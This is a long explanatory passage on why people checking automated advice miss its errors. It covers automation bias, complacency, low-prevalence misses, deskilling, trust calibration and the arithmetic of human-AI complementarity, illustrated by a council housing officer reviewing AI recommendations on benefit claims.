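The experiment had only nine pilots per group, but it is valuable because the unaided group makes it possible to tell whether wrong advice did harm or merely failed to help. On the housing officer's screen, "£200 each month from the same account" is a status message and "refuse" is a command. The status message could also mislead her if the system had misread the statement, but by analogy with the pilots, she would be more likely to recover from that than from a wrong command.

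### When the aid is usually right

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment that separately varied the type of advice and how often it was wrong. Eighteen participants did a simulated military task, matching friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure. They worked unaided, with information automation that organised the relevant facts and left the choice to them, or with decision automation. The decision automation offered either a prioritised list of all possible pairings, the best few, or only the best one.

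The aids were correct either 60% or 80% of the time. People worked faster with reliable advice than without an aid. At 80% reliability, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of decision automation than with information automation. At 60%, its errors hurt performance with both kinds.

The difference between presenting facts and recommending an action appeared with the more reliable aid, which was right four times out of five. One likely reason is that participants who received recommendations relied on them, while those who had only facts still had to compare the options. Whether the aid proposed one pairing or a ranked list also made little difference, so a council that replaced a single recommendation, such as "refuse", with a ranked list of outcomes could not count on its officers catching more errors.

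Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable decisions to provide information support, or tools for inspecting the raw data. Even the more reliable aid in their experiment was wrong in one of every five trials, and a council would be unlikely to buy such an unreliable system. The experiment does not show what happens when an aid is right 95% or 99% of the time and an officer might go a whole day without seeing an error.

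Officers can catch a smaller share of the machine's errors and still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose the council's system is wrong in 10 claims out of 100. The officers catch four of these errors but wrongly override one good recommendation, which leaves seven wrong decisions. The council then buys a better model that is wrong in five claims out of 100. The officers trust it more, catch only one error and override no good recommendations, which leaves four wrong decisions. Their catch rate has fallen from 40% to 20%, but more claimants get the right decision.

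The council might reasonably prefer the better model, although all four remaining mistakes now come from the system and may keep affecting the same kind of claimant.

### Nuclear operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned a simulated task shortly before. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used anyone other than students, and they found little sign of the trade-off in those four. The experiment with air traffic controllers, for example, showed no reliable effect of automation on any outcome.

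Their tally also has weaknesses. One of the four experiments had only six participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Another was the icing study, for which the meta-analysis recorded only the aid's benefit in routine use, because the aid never broke down completely. The tally therefore leaves out the harm that wrong advice did to the professional pilots in that study.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test with licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room. Eight crews of three worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. A valve stuck in every scenario. The crews' situation awareness had been predicted to fall as the degree of automation increased, but it rose. Neither their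 workload nor their handling of the fault changed reliably.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already described what appears to be the same experiment, along with three other simulator studies, in a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The presentation included a 2009 study in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators stepped in when systems failed. They searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events and had experts examine 17 probable cases, but did not find the expected drop in performance. For another study, they tried to calculate from simulator records how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, and found they could justify almost any ranking depending on the formula. If that is true of real work in general, researchers will struggle to test the hypothesis outside the laboratory, because they cannot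 say which job is more automated.

The proponents, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. They objected mainly that the equipment had failed rather than the automation. The valve stuck, but the computer system that guided the crews through the procedure kept working correctly. A better guidance system could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack hypothesis is about what happens when the system itself becomes unavailable or suggests the wrong step.

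They also questioned the measure of awareness. The questionnaire asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning listed this result in their presentation as support for the lumberjack model, but gave it less weight than the unchanged performance.

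In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. For an operator, the line between a failed plant and a failed aid may be less clear than the critics suggest, because an aid that receives a false sensor reading will give bad guidance while working as designed. The council's system can likewise give bad guidance when it draws a sensible conclusion from an incomplete summary.

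The objection about the valve is serious, though, for anyone who wants to know how people handle wrong advice. The crews' computer system never gave them bad advice. Every scenario also included a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that automation always dulls professionals' awareness. Wickens and colleagues accept that the pooled studies included few professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the hypothesis as an open question for complex work.

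Evidence from the railways similarly suggests that more automation need not make difficult periods harder. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues (2015) compared three levels of automation in simulated railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level. They thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

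### From control rooms to offices

A pilot who follows a wrong command in icing conditions may feel the aircraft shake within seconds. A housing officer who wrongly refuses a claim learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals, the appeal succeeds and somebody tells her, perhaps months later.

The council's own statistics can also understate the problem. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims in a year and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If 20 of those 100 claimants appeal and win, a council that counts only successful appeals would put its error rate at 2%, when the true rate is 10%. Overpayments are even less visible, because people who receive too much have little reason to complain.

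This lack of feedback could make the lumberjack effect worse in offices than in experiments. People often miss an automated aid's first failure, then get better at detecting later ones because the first put them on guard. An officer who never hears about her first mistake doesn't get that warning. Most experiments also present several failures in one session, so participants get more practice at catching errors than she does.

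Other differences work in the officer's favour. A pilot who has lost track of events has to reconstruct them during an emergency, while the aircraft keeps moving. A claim doesn't change while the officer reads it, so if she suspects something, she can open the form, find the note about the loan and know as much as if she had read the file from the start. She still needs time and a reason to be suspicious.

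The findings on breakdowns are the least relevant to wrong refusals, because when a council's software stops working, everyone notices and the claims wait. The main danger then is that officers who have relied on summaries for years have become slow or careless at assessing a claim by hand. The icing and targeting experiments are closer to the officer's situation, because the aid kept running and gave bad advice. They give some reason to expect that an officer will catch fewer errors when the system recommends an outcome than when it only presents evidence. They can't be used to estimate how many fewer, because the participants had seconds to act and none of them was applying benefit rules to bank statements.

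The experimenters also knew the right answer to every trial, but a council usually doesn't know the right decision on every claim. To test the hypothesis in its own office, a council could have experienced staff settle the correct outcome of a set of old claims from the full files. Some officers would then decide these claims with the evidence alone, and others with the evidence and a recommendation. The set would have to include claims the system wrongly recommended approving and claims it wrongly recommended refusing, and the officers should not know how many there were.

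## Why do people miss the errors of a machine they are checking?

When a machine is usually right, the people who check it look at the evidence less often and less closely. They have other work to do, and skipping a check usually has no consequences for them. Some people do look at the evidence and still side with the machine when it is wrong. Psychologists study these failures as automation complacency and automation bias.

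### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The housing officer is complacent if she stops opening bank statements because the summaries have been accurate for weeks. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, call this mental short cut a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The officer shows this bias if she reads "refuse: undeclared income" and adopts it as her own finding.

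Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Refusing the retired driver's claim would be an error of commission, because his note on page four contradicts the advice.

The distinction comes from cockpits, where a warning system is silent most of the time. It is less clear in an office where the system makes a recommendation on every claim. If the system overlooks a claimant's wages and recommends payment, the officer who pays has both followed wrong advice and missed something the system did not flag.

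### A steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either low or high throughout. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

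After about 20 minutes, the people monitoring a routine that performed at a constant level were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those monitoring one whose performance changed. The quality of the machine cannot fully explain this, because some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout. People may keep watching a machine more closely when its performance keeps changing.

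Participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the system was their only task, however reliable the automated routine was. They missed failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The housing officer's attention is also divided, because she has a phone, an inbox and a daily target, and her system performs much the same from one day to the next.

### With and without an aid

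The 1993 experiment compared different kinds of automation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct comparison of people with and without an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the main error rates. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

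| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students almost never missed the six unannounced events, so those events were not hard to see. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aided group was still five percentage points more accurate overall, because the aid was right about most events. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would therefore not notice the new errors.

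The students made these errors even though they knew the aid could be wrong. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The experimenters asked about responsibility only afterwards, so some students may have been explaining their own lapses.

### Professional pilots

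Mosier and colleagues also tested professional pilots of highly automated airliners on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's alert. During the flight, the computer gave a false fire alert.

Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had acted against a rule they knew and agreed with, though a pilot who thinks an engine may be burning has good reason to act fast. An officer may likewise say sincerely that she always checks the file, and still approve a recommendation without checking it.

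The experimenters also told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This suggests that a council may achieve little by requiring an officer's signature unless she already feels responsible for the decision. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs that had not been there. An officer's written reasons could similarly list evidence she never looked at.

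### How attention drifts

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies of both and argued that they overlap, with attention at the centre of each. Their account has five steps:

1. A person begins with some tendency to check the machine less. It depends on the person's experience and attitude to technology, and on how reliable and steady the machine is.
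2. Circumstances turn the tendency into neglect. Other tasks compete for attention, or the person is tired.
3. The person either does not look at the underlying evidence or looks at it without taking it in.
4. The machine is usually right, so the neglect does no harm. The person learns that checking is unnecessary and does even less of it.
5. Eventually the machine is wrong and the neglect leads to an error of omission or commission. If the person finds out, they trust the machine less and check more. If not, the fourth step simply continues.

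The housing officer can go through the first four steps without deciding to be careless. In her first week she opens every file. In the third week the phone rings while she is reading a bank statement, so she accepts the recommendation, and nothing bad happens. By the third month she opens a file only if the summary looks odd.

Making people open the evidence may not be enough, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by a language model, told them that the model was right most of the time, and let them check its claims online. After checking, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who starts from the machine's answer already has a belief to confirm. For example, an officer who opens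 a bank statement to check a system's report of £200 a month in "undeclared income" will find the payments, and may take them as confirmation that the system is right.

Highlighting can have a similar effect. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses earlier research in which computer-generated marks on medical scans did harm largely because readers relied on them too much. The effect was particularly strong when the marks were visible from the start. The housing officer may likewise read the two highlighted lines on her screen and look no further.

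Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and simple instructions do not remove them. Skitka tested such instructions in a second experiment with 144 students. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen or giving students a partner to help watch.

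Explaining the two kinds of error to the students, and how to avoid them, did help somewhat. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The explanation probably reminded them to check an instruction when one appeared, but when the aid gave no instruction, nothing on the screen reminded them to check. One of the measures that failed was a prompt to check, similar to a council adding "please check the evidence" to every recommendation.

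### Six errors a week

Suppose the council decides that an officer can review 60 claims a day instead of 30, because the system does the reading. She has seven and a half minutes for each. The council has also bought a better model, which gives wrong advice in 2% of cases. In a five-day week she reviews 300 claims, and about six of them come with wrong advice.

If an AI gets one claim in 50 wrong, and the errors are spread at random, an officer who reviews 60 claims a day will see no errors on about three days in ten (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30). On those days, checking every file thoroughly gives the same results as clicking "accept" 60 times, but takes longer.

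Suppose an officer reviews 300 claims in a week and catches two of the system's six errors. She counts the four she missed as correct advice, so the system seems to her to be right 99.3% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. If this makes her check less, and she catches only one error the next week, the system will appear to have improved to 99.7%. An appeal would probably come too late to correct her impression.

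Long stretches without errors also make it harder to pay attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, draws on this research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information where little happens for much more than half an hour. She adds that making people write down the readings does not solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

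The officer's work is more varied than watching a dial, since every claim is about a different person. It may be closer to searching images for something that is rarely there, as airport screeners do. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to this effect too.

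Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading theory that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. Some of the misses are due to haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people responded faster when targets were rare, and that letting them correct their responses reduced the misses.

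The rarity of each type of error may matter as well as the overall rate. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The six errors that reach the officer each week could be of many types, such as a misread date, a wrong rent figure or a missing note. If the system leaves out a decisive note in one claim in 1,000, she will get such a claim about once every three weeks, and may not think to look for the missing note.

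### Does rarity matter without feedback?

In many of these experiments, participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Officers don't get this feedback, and recent studies disagree about how much difference that makes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the images. Among the 106 people who received feedback, misses rose when the T was rare. Among the 98 who received none, misses did not reliably change when the T was rare, but false alarms increased. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

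If officers behaved in the same way, they would question more good recommendations when errors were rare, without necessarily missing more bad ones. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), participants also received no feedback, and they did miss more targets when targets were rare. Sixty people did 1,420 searches each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

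The officer's week is probably more like the second experiment. Her targets are even rarer, and nearly all of her hundreds of reviews end the same way. Neither experiment can predict her miss rate, because finding a T takes a second or two and needs no knowledge of benefit rules. But they suggest that boredom could make her miss errors even if she never learns how rare they are. If a council started telling officers about their mistakes, the officers would also learn that the system is nearly always right.

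### Skills that nobody practises

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote her 1983 paper about chemical plants, power stations and other industrial processes. She observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate and to supervise the machine that does the rest. One irony is that stepping in when something unusual goes wrong takes more skill than running the plant normally, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that built that skill.

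Bainbridge describes how operators lose skills they don't practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall. An operator who has only been monitoring a process knows less about its current state and needs time to catch up. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that the next generation could not be expected to have the same skills.

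Later evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills are especially at risk. Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what had gone wrong. Casner told Inside Science that pilots lose skills they don't use, and recommended practice in simulators or on actual flights.

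*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, provides a recent example from medicine. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in workload may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within a few months of the AI's introduction.

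Assessing a benefit claim is a thinking skill of the sort that Casner's pilots were losing. An officer who has assessed claims for ten years has learned from reading the forms that families often lend each other money, and that claimants explain these loans in odd places on the form. A colleague who joined after the council bought the system has read mostly summaries and may never have seen a note like the retired driver's.

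Without relevant knowledge, a checker has little basis for disagreeing with the machine. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They concluded that the people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Bainbridge had made a similar point about computers in industrial plants, arguing that an organisation that installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a task gives people an impossible job when it asks them to judge whether the computer is right.

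The job is difficult but possible in the housing office, since an officer can read the form and phone the claimant. She will do both less well if she does them only a few times a year. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on human training.

### When checking less is reasonable

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". They argued that a missed error does not prove complacency, because attention is limited and checking a reliable machine takes time from other things. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine failed. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked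 less often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to identify complacency in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applies these penalties to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently at first, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This finding weakens the usual interpretation of experiments like the one from 1993, in which detection was poor after 20 minutes.

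The results for students with and without an aid are harder to explain as a sensible way to save attention. If the aided students had been saving attention for the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided students, but they did not. Both groups rated the work as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. Relying on an aid that was right 94% of the time was reasonable, but the aided students missed events without doing visibly better at anything else.

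The council could work out a standard for the housing officer's checking. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and checking the whole file takes 15. With one error in every 50 claims, she spends 700 extra minutes, or nearly 12 hours, for each error she finds, which costs about £233 at £20 an hour. If the error would have cost a claimant £120 a week in rent support for three months, the loss is about £1,560, so checking every file is well worth the money.

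But she cannot fully check every file. Sixty full checks would take 15 hours, and she works seven and a half. If she spends one minute on every claim and uses the remaining time for full checks, she can do 27 a day. If she chose those 27 at random, she would catch 45% of the errors, or between two and three of the six each week. She would miss more than half the system's errors without being complacent. The council's target of 60 would be the reason claims were checked less than the stakes warrant.

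## How far should an officer trust the advice?

An officer should trust the advice to the extent that the system is reliable on the kind of claim she is reviewing. That reliability is hard to judge because she rarely learns which recommendations were wrong, and the same system may be excellent at adding up deposits but poor at noticing a claimant's note. Psychologists have described several ways trust in a machine can fail to match its abilities. A simple calculation shows how well the officer must tell good advice from bad for her review to improve on the system's decisions alone.

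### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person who trusts could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, such as clicking "accept". In the model they adopt from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow.

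Circumstances often prevent officers from acting on their trust or distrust of the system. An officer who distrusts it may still accept its recommendation because she has four minutes left for the claim, and another who trusts it completely may phone every claimant because her supervisor insists. Lee and See also list workload and people's confidence in their own ability as influences on reliance. A training course could therefore make officers more sceptical on a questionnaire without changing their decisions.

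Trusting people can still be careful checkers. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with an automatic system of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

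Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. If the council's system gives the right advice on 90% of claims, an officer who believes the figure is 99% overtrusts it, and one who believes it is 60% distrusts it. Caseworkers have had trouble judging how accurate a chatbot is, so good calibration is hard to achieve.

An officer whose trust matches the system's average accuracy can still misjudge its advice on particular kinds of claim. Suppose 70 claims in 100 are simple, with one employer and a set of payslips, and the system gets 99% of these right. The other 30 involve irregular deposits, and it gets 69% of those right. Overall it is right 90% of the time. An officer who assumes it is 90% reliable on every claim will trust it too little on the simple claims and far too much on the others.

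Lee and See use the term "resolution" for the missing quality, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution helps the officer decide where to spend her time. Of the ten or so errors in those 100 claims, about nine are among the 30 with irregular deposits. If she has time to check 30 files fully, and a full check always finds the error, she would catch about nine errors by choosing the irregular files, compared with about three by choosing at random.

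Trust can also be more or less specific. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity judges each part of the system separately, and may trust its arithmetic more than its summaries of what claimants write. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes when the system's capability does. For example, she would check more in the week after the government changed the rules on income, when the system might still be applying the old ones. To do either, she needs accuracy figures for each type of claim and each function, not just a single figure from the supplier.

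### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

The housing officer could use evidence about the system's performance, process and purpose. Its record on pension claims is evidence about performance. If she knows that it reads the boxes on a form more reliably than the free text, she knows something about its process, and can guess that it might misread a note on page four. If the supplier first built the system to find fraud, that purpose gives her a reason to check its refusals more carefully, since the designers may have put little effort into finding people who qualify.

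Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. An officer who knows only the system's track record may stop believing it after three bad recommendations in one morning. A colleague who also knows that the council's scanner is misreading a new version of the pension letter will distrust the system's advice only on claims that contain that letter.

### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation that would help. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

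Parasuraman and Riley's third term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without properly considering how this affects people's performance. Bainbridge had made a similar complaint about industrial plants. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse also encourages the other two faults. This is plausible if, for example, a council doubles its officers' daily target because the software does the reading.

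False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the thing a system looks for is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants have undeclared income. The system correctly flags 19 of them (95%), but it also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). Only 28% of its 68 warnings are right, although the supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy on both groups. An officer who checks these warnings will soon learn to expect a false one. The council could set the system to flag fewer people, but the system would then miss more of the 20. Parasuraman and Riley say that designers often set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the thing they want to detect is.

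Visible errors can damage trust even in good systems. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students, helped by an automated aid, judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. A council that tells its officers why the system makes mistakes may therefore reassure them more than it should.

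An officer will probably hear about some of the AI's errors more often than others. She may discover a wrongful accusation when she phones the claimant, but overpaid claimants seldom complain. She could easily come to distrust the AI's refusals and overtrust its approvals, whatever the true error rates are.

People may also be reluctant to act on an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants with advice from a model judged whether statements were deceptive. The model was right about 90% of the time and the participants 76%, so they would have done much better by always following it. A recommendation to refuse for undeclared income is a similar accusation, though the officer has bank statements to check and the participants had much less evidence.

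### The right amount of reliance on the wrong claims

Two officers with the same override rate can make very different numbers of mistakes, so the rate is a poor measure of whether they rely on the system properly. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

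For this reason, some researchers define appropriate reliance by what happens in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the concept, adopts the definition that people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

Reliance is also hard to measure when the officer and the system agree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance only for cases in which the human's own answer differs from the AI's, because otherwise no one can tell whose answer the person followed. Suppose the officer would have reached the same answer as the system on 85 of 100 claims without its advice. Of the other 15, she accepts the system's answer on ten. Her acceptance rate is 95%, but her reliance is ten out of 15, or 67%. The council can calculate her reliance only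 if she records her own view before she sees the recommendation.

### When is the officer better than the system alone?

Complementarity is the case in which human and AI together do better than either alone. The condition for it follows from three quantities:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right.
- *c* is the share of its right recommendations that the officer accepts.
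- *o* is the share of its wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right answer.

A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the officer accepted its advice, which happens in a share *ac* of all claims, or the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*o*. Adding them gives

joint accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*o*.

The pair beats the AI alone if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ac* from both sides gives the condition

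(1 − *a*)*o* > *a*(1 − *c*).

An officer's review improves accuracy only if the errors she corrects outnumber the correct recommendations she overturns.

Suppose she corrects 30% of the system's errors, so *o* = 0.30. The table shows what happens in 1,000 claims.

| AI's accuracy (*a*) | Right advice accepted (*c*) | Errors corrected | Right advice overturned | Joint accuracy | Better than the AI alone? |
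|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 30 | 45 | 0.885 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 30 | 27 | 0.903 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 3 | about 50 | 0.944 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 3 | about 30 | 0.963 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 3 | about 2 | 0.991 | Yes |

An officer who overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations from a 90% accurate system must accept more than 96.7% of the right ones to improve on it. If the system is 99% accurate, she must accept more than 99.7%, which allows fewer than three wrongful overrides in 990 right recommendations. In general, *o* / (1 − *c*) must exceed *a* / (1 − *a*), where *o* is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, *c* is the share of right ones she accepts, and *a* is the system's accuracy. She must therefore be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one when the system is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times as likely when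 it is 99% accurate.

The second and fourth rows describe an officer with the same habits. Her review raises the older system's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but lowers the better system's by 2.7. Claimants as a group are still better off after the upgrade, because joint accuracy rises from 0.903 to 0.963. She might well do worse with the better system than the table suggests, since its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

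A change that leads people to accept more right advice can also lead them to accept more wrong advice, raising *c* and lowering *o*. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two conclusions agreed or conflicted.

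Beating the officer alone is a separate condition. If *h* is her accuracy without the system, the pair has to satisfy

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*o* > *h*.

If she gets 80% of claims right by herself, every row of the table passes this test. If she is an experienced officer who gets 92% right, the first two rows fail, and the council would have done better to let her decide without the AI's advice. Complementarity requires both conditions to hold. *h* also depends on time, because an officer with 15 minutes for each claim will probably do better unaided than one with seven and a half.

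### The cost of considering advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, did a similar analysis with the expert systems of the 1980s in mind. They also accounted for the time people spend thinking about advice. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and gets only 40% of those problems right. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone.

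Lehner and colleagues then gave the user a moderate ability to tell right advice from wrong, accepting 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Accuracy rose to 66%, which was above the unaided user's accuracy but not above the aid's. They concluded that someone who cannot tell when the aid is likely to be wrong should either always accept its advice or always ignore it.

The pair could do much better. If the aid and the user in this example made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right 88% of the time, but the pair can only reach that accuracy if someone knows which one to believe. Lehner and colleagues suggested teaching users roughly how the aid works, or building in rules that flag when users should probably ignore it. They also warned against designing aids to imitate human experts, because an aid that fails on the same problems as its user is less useful.

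### What 106 experiments found

The best-known test of complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the co-pilot model.

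The measure they used, Hedges' *g*, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, so results from different tasks can be compared. Researchers usually consider a value of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
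| The same, in tasks of creating | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
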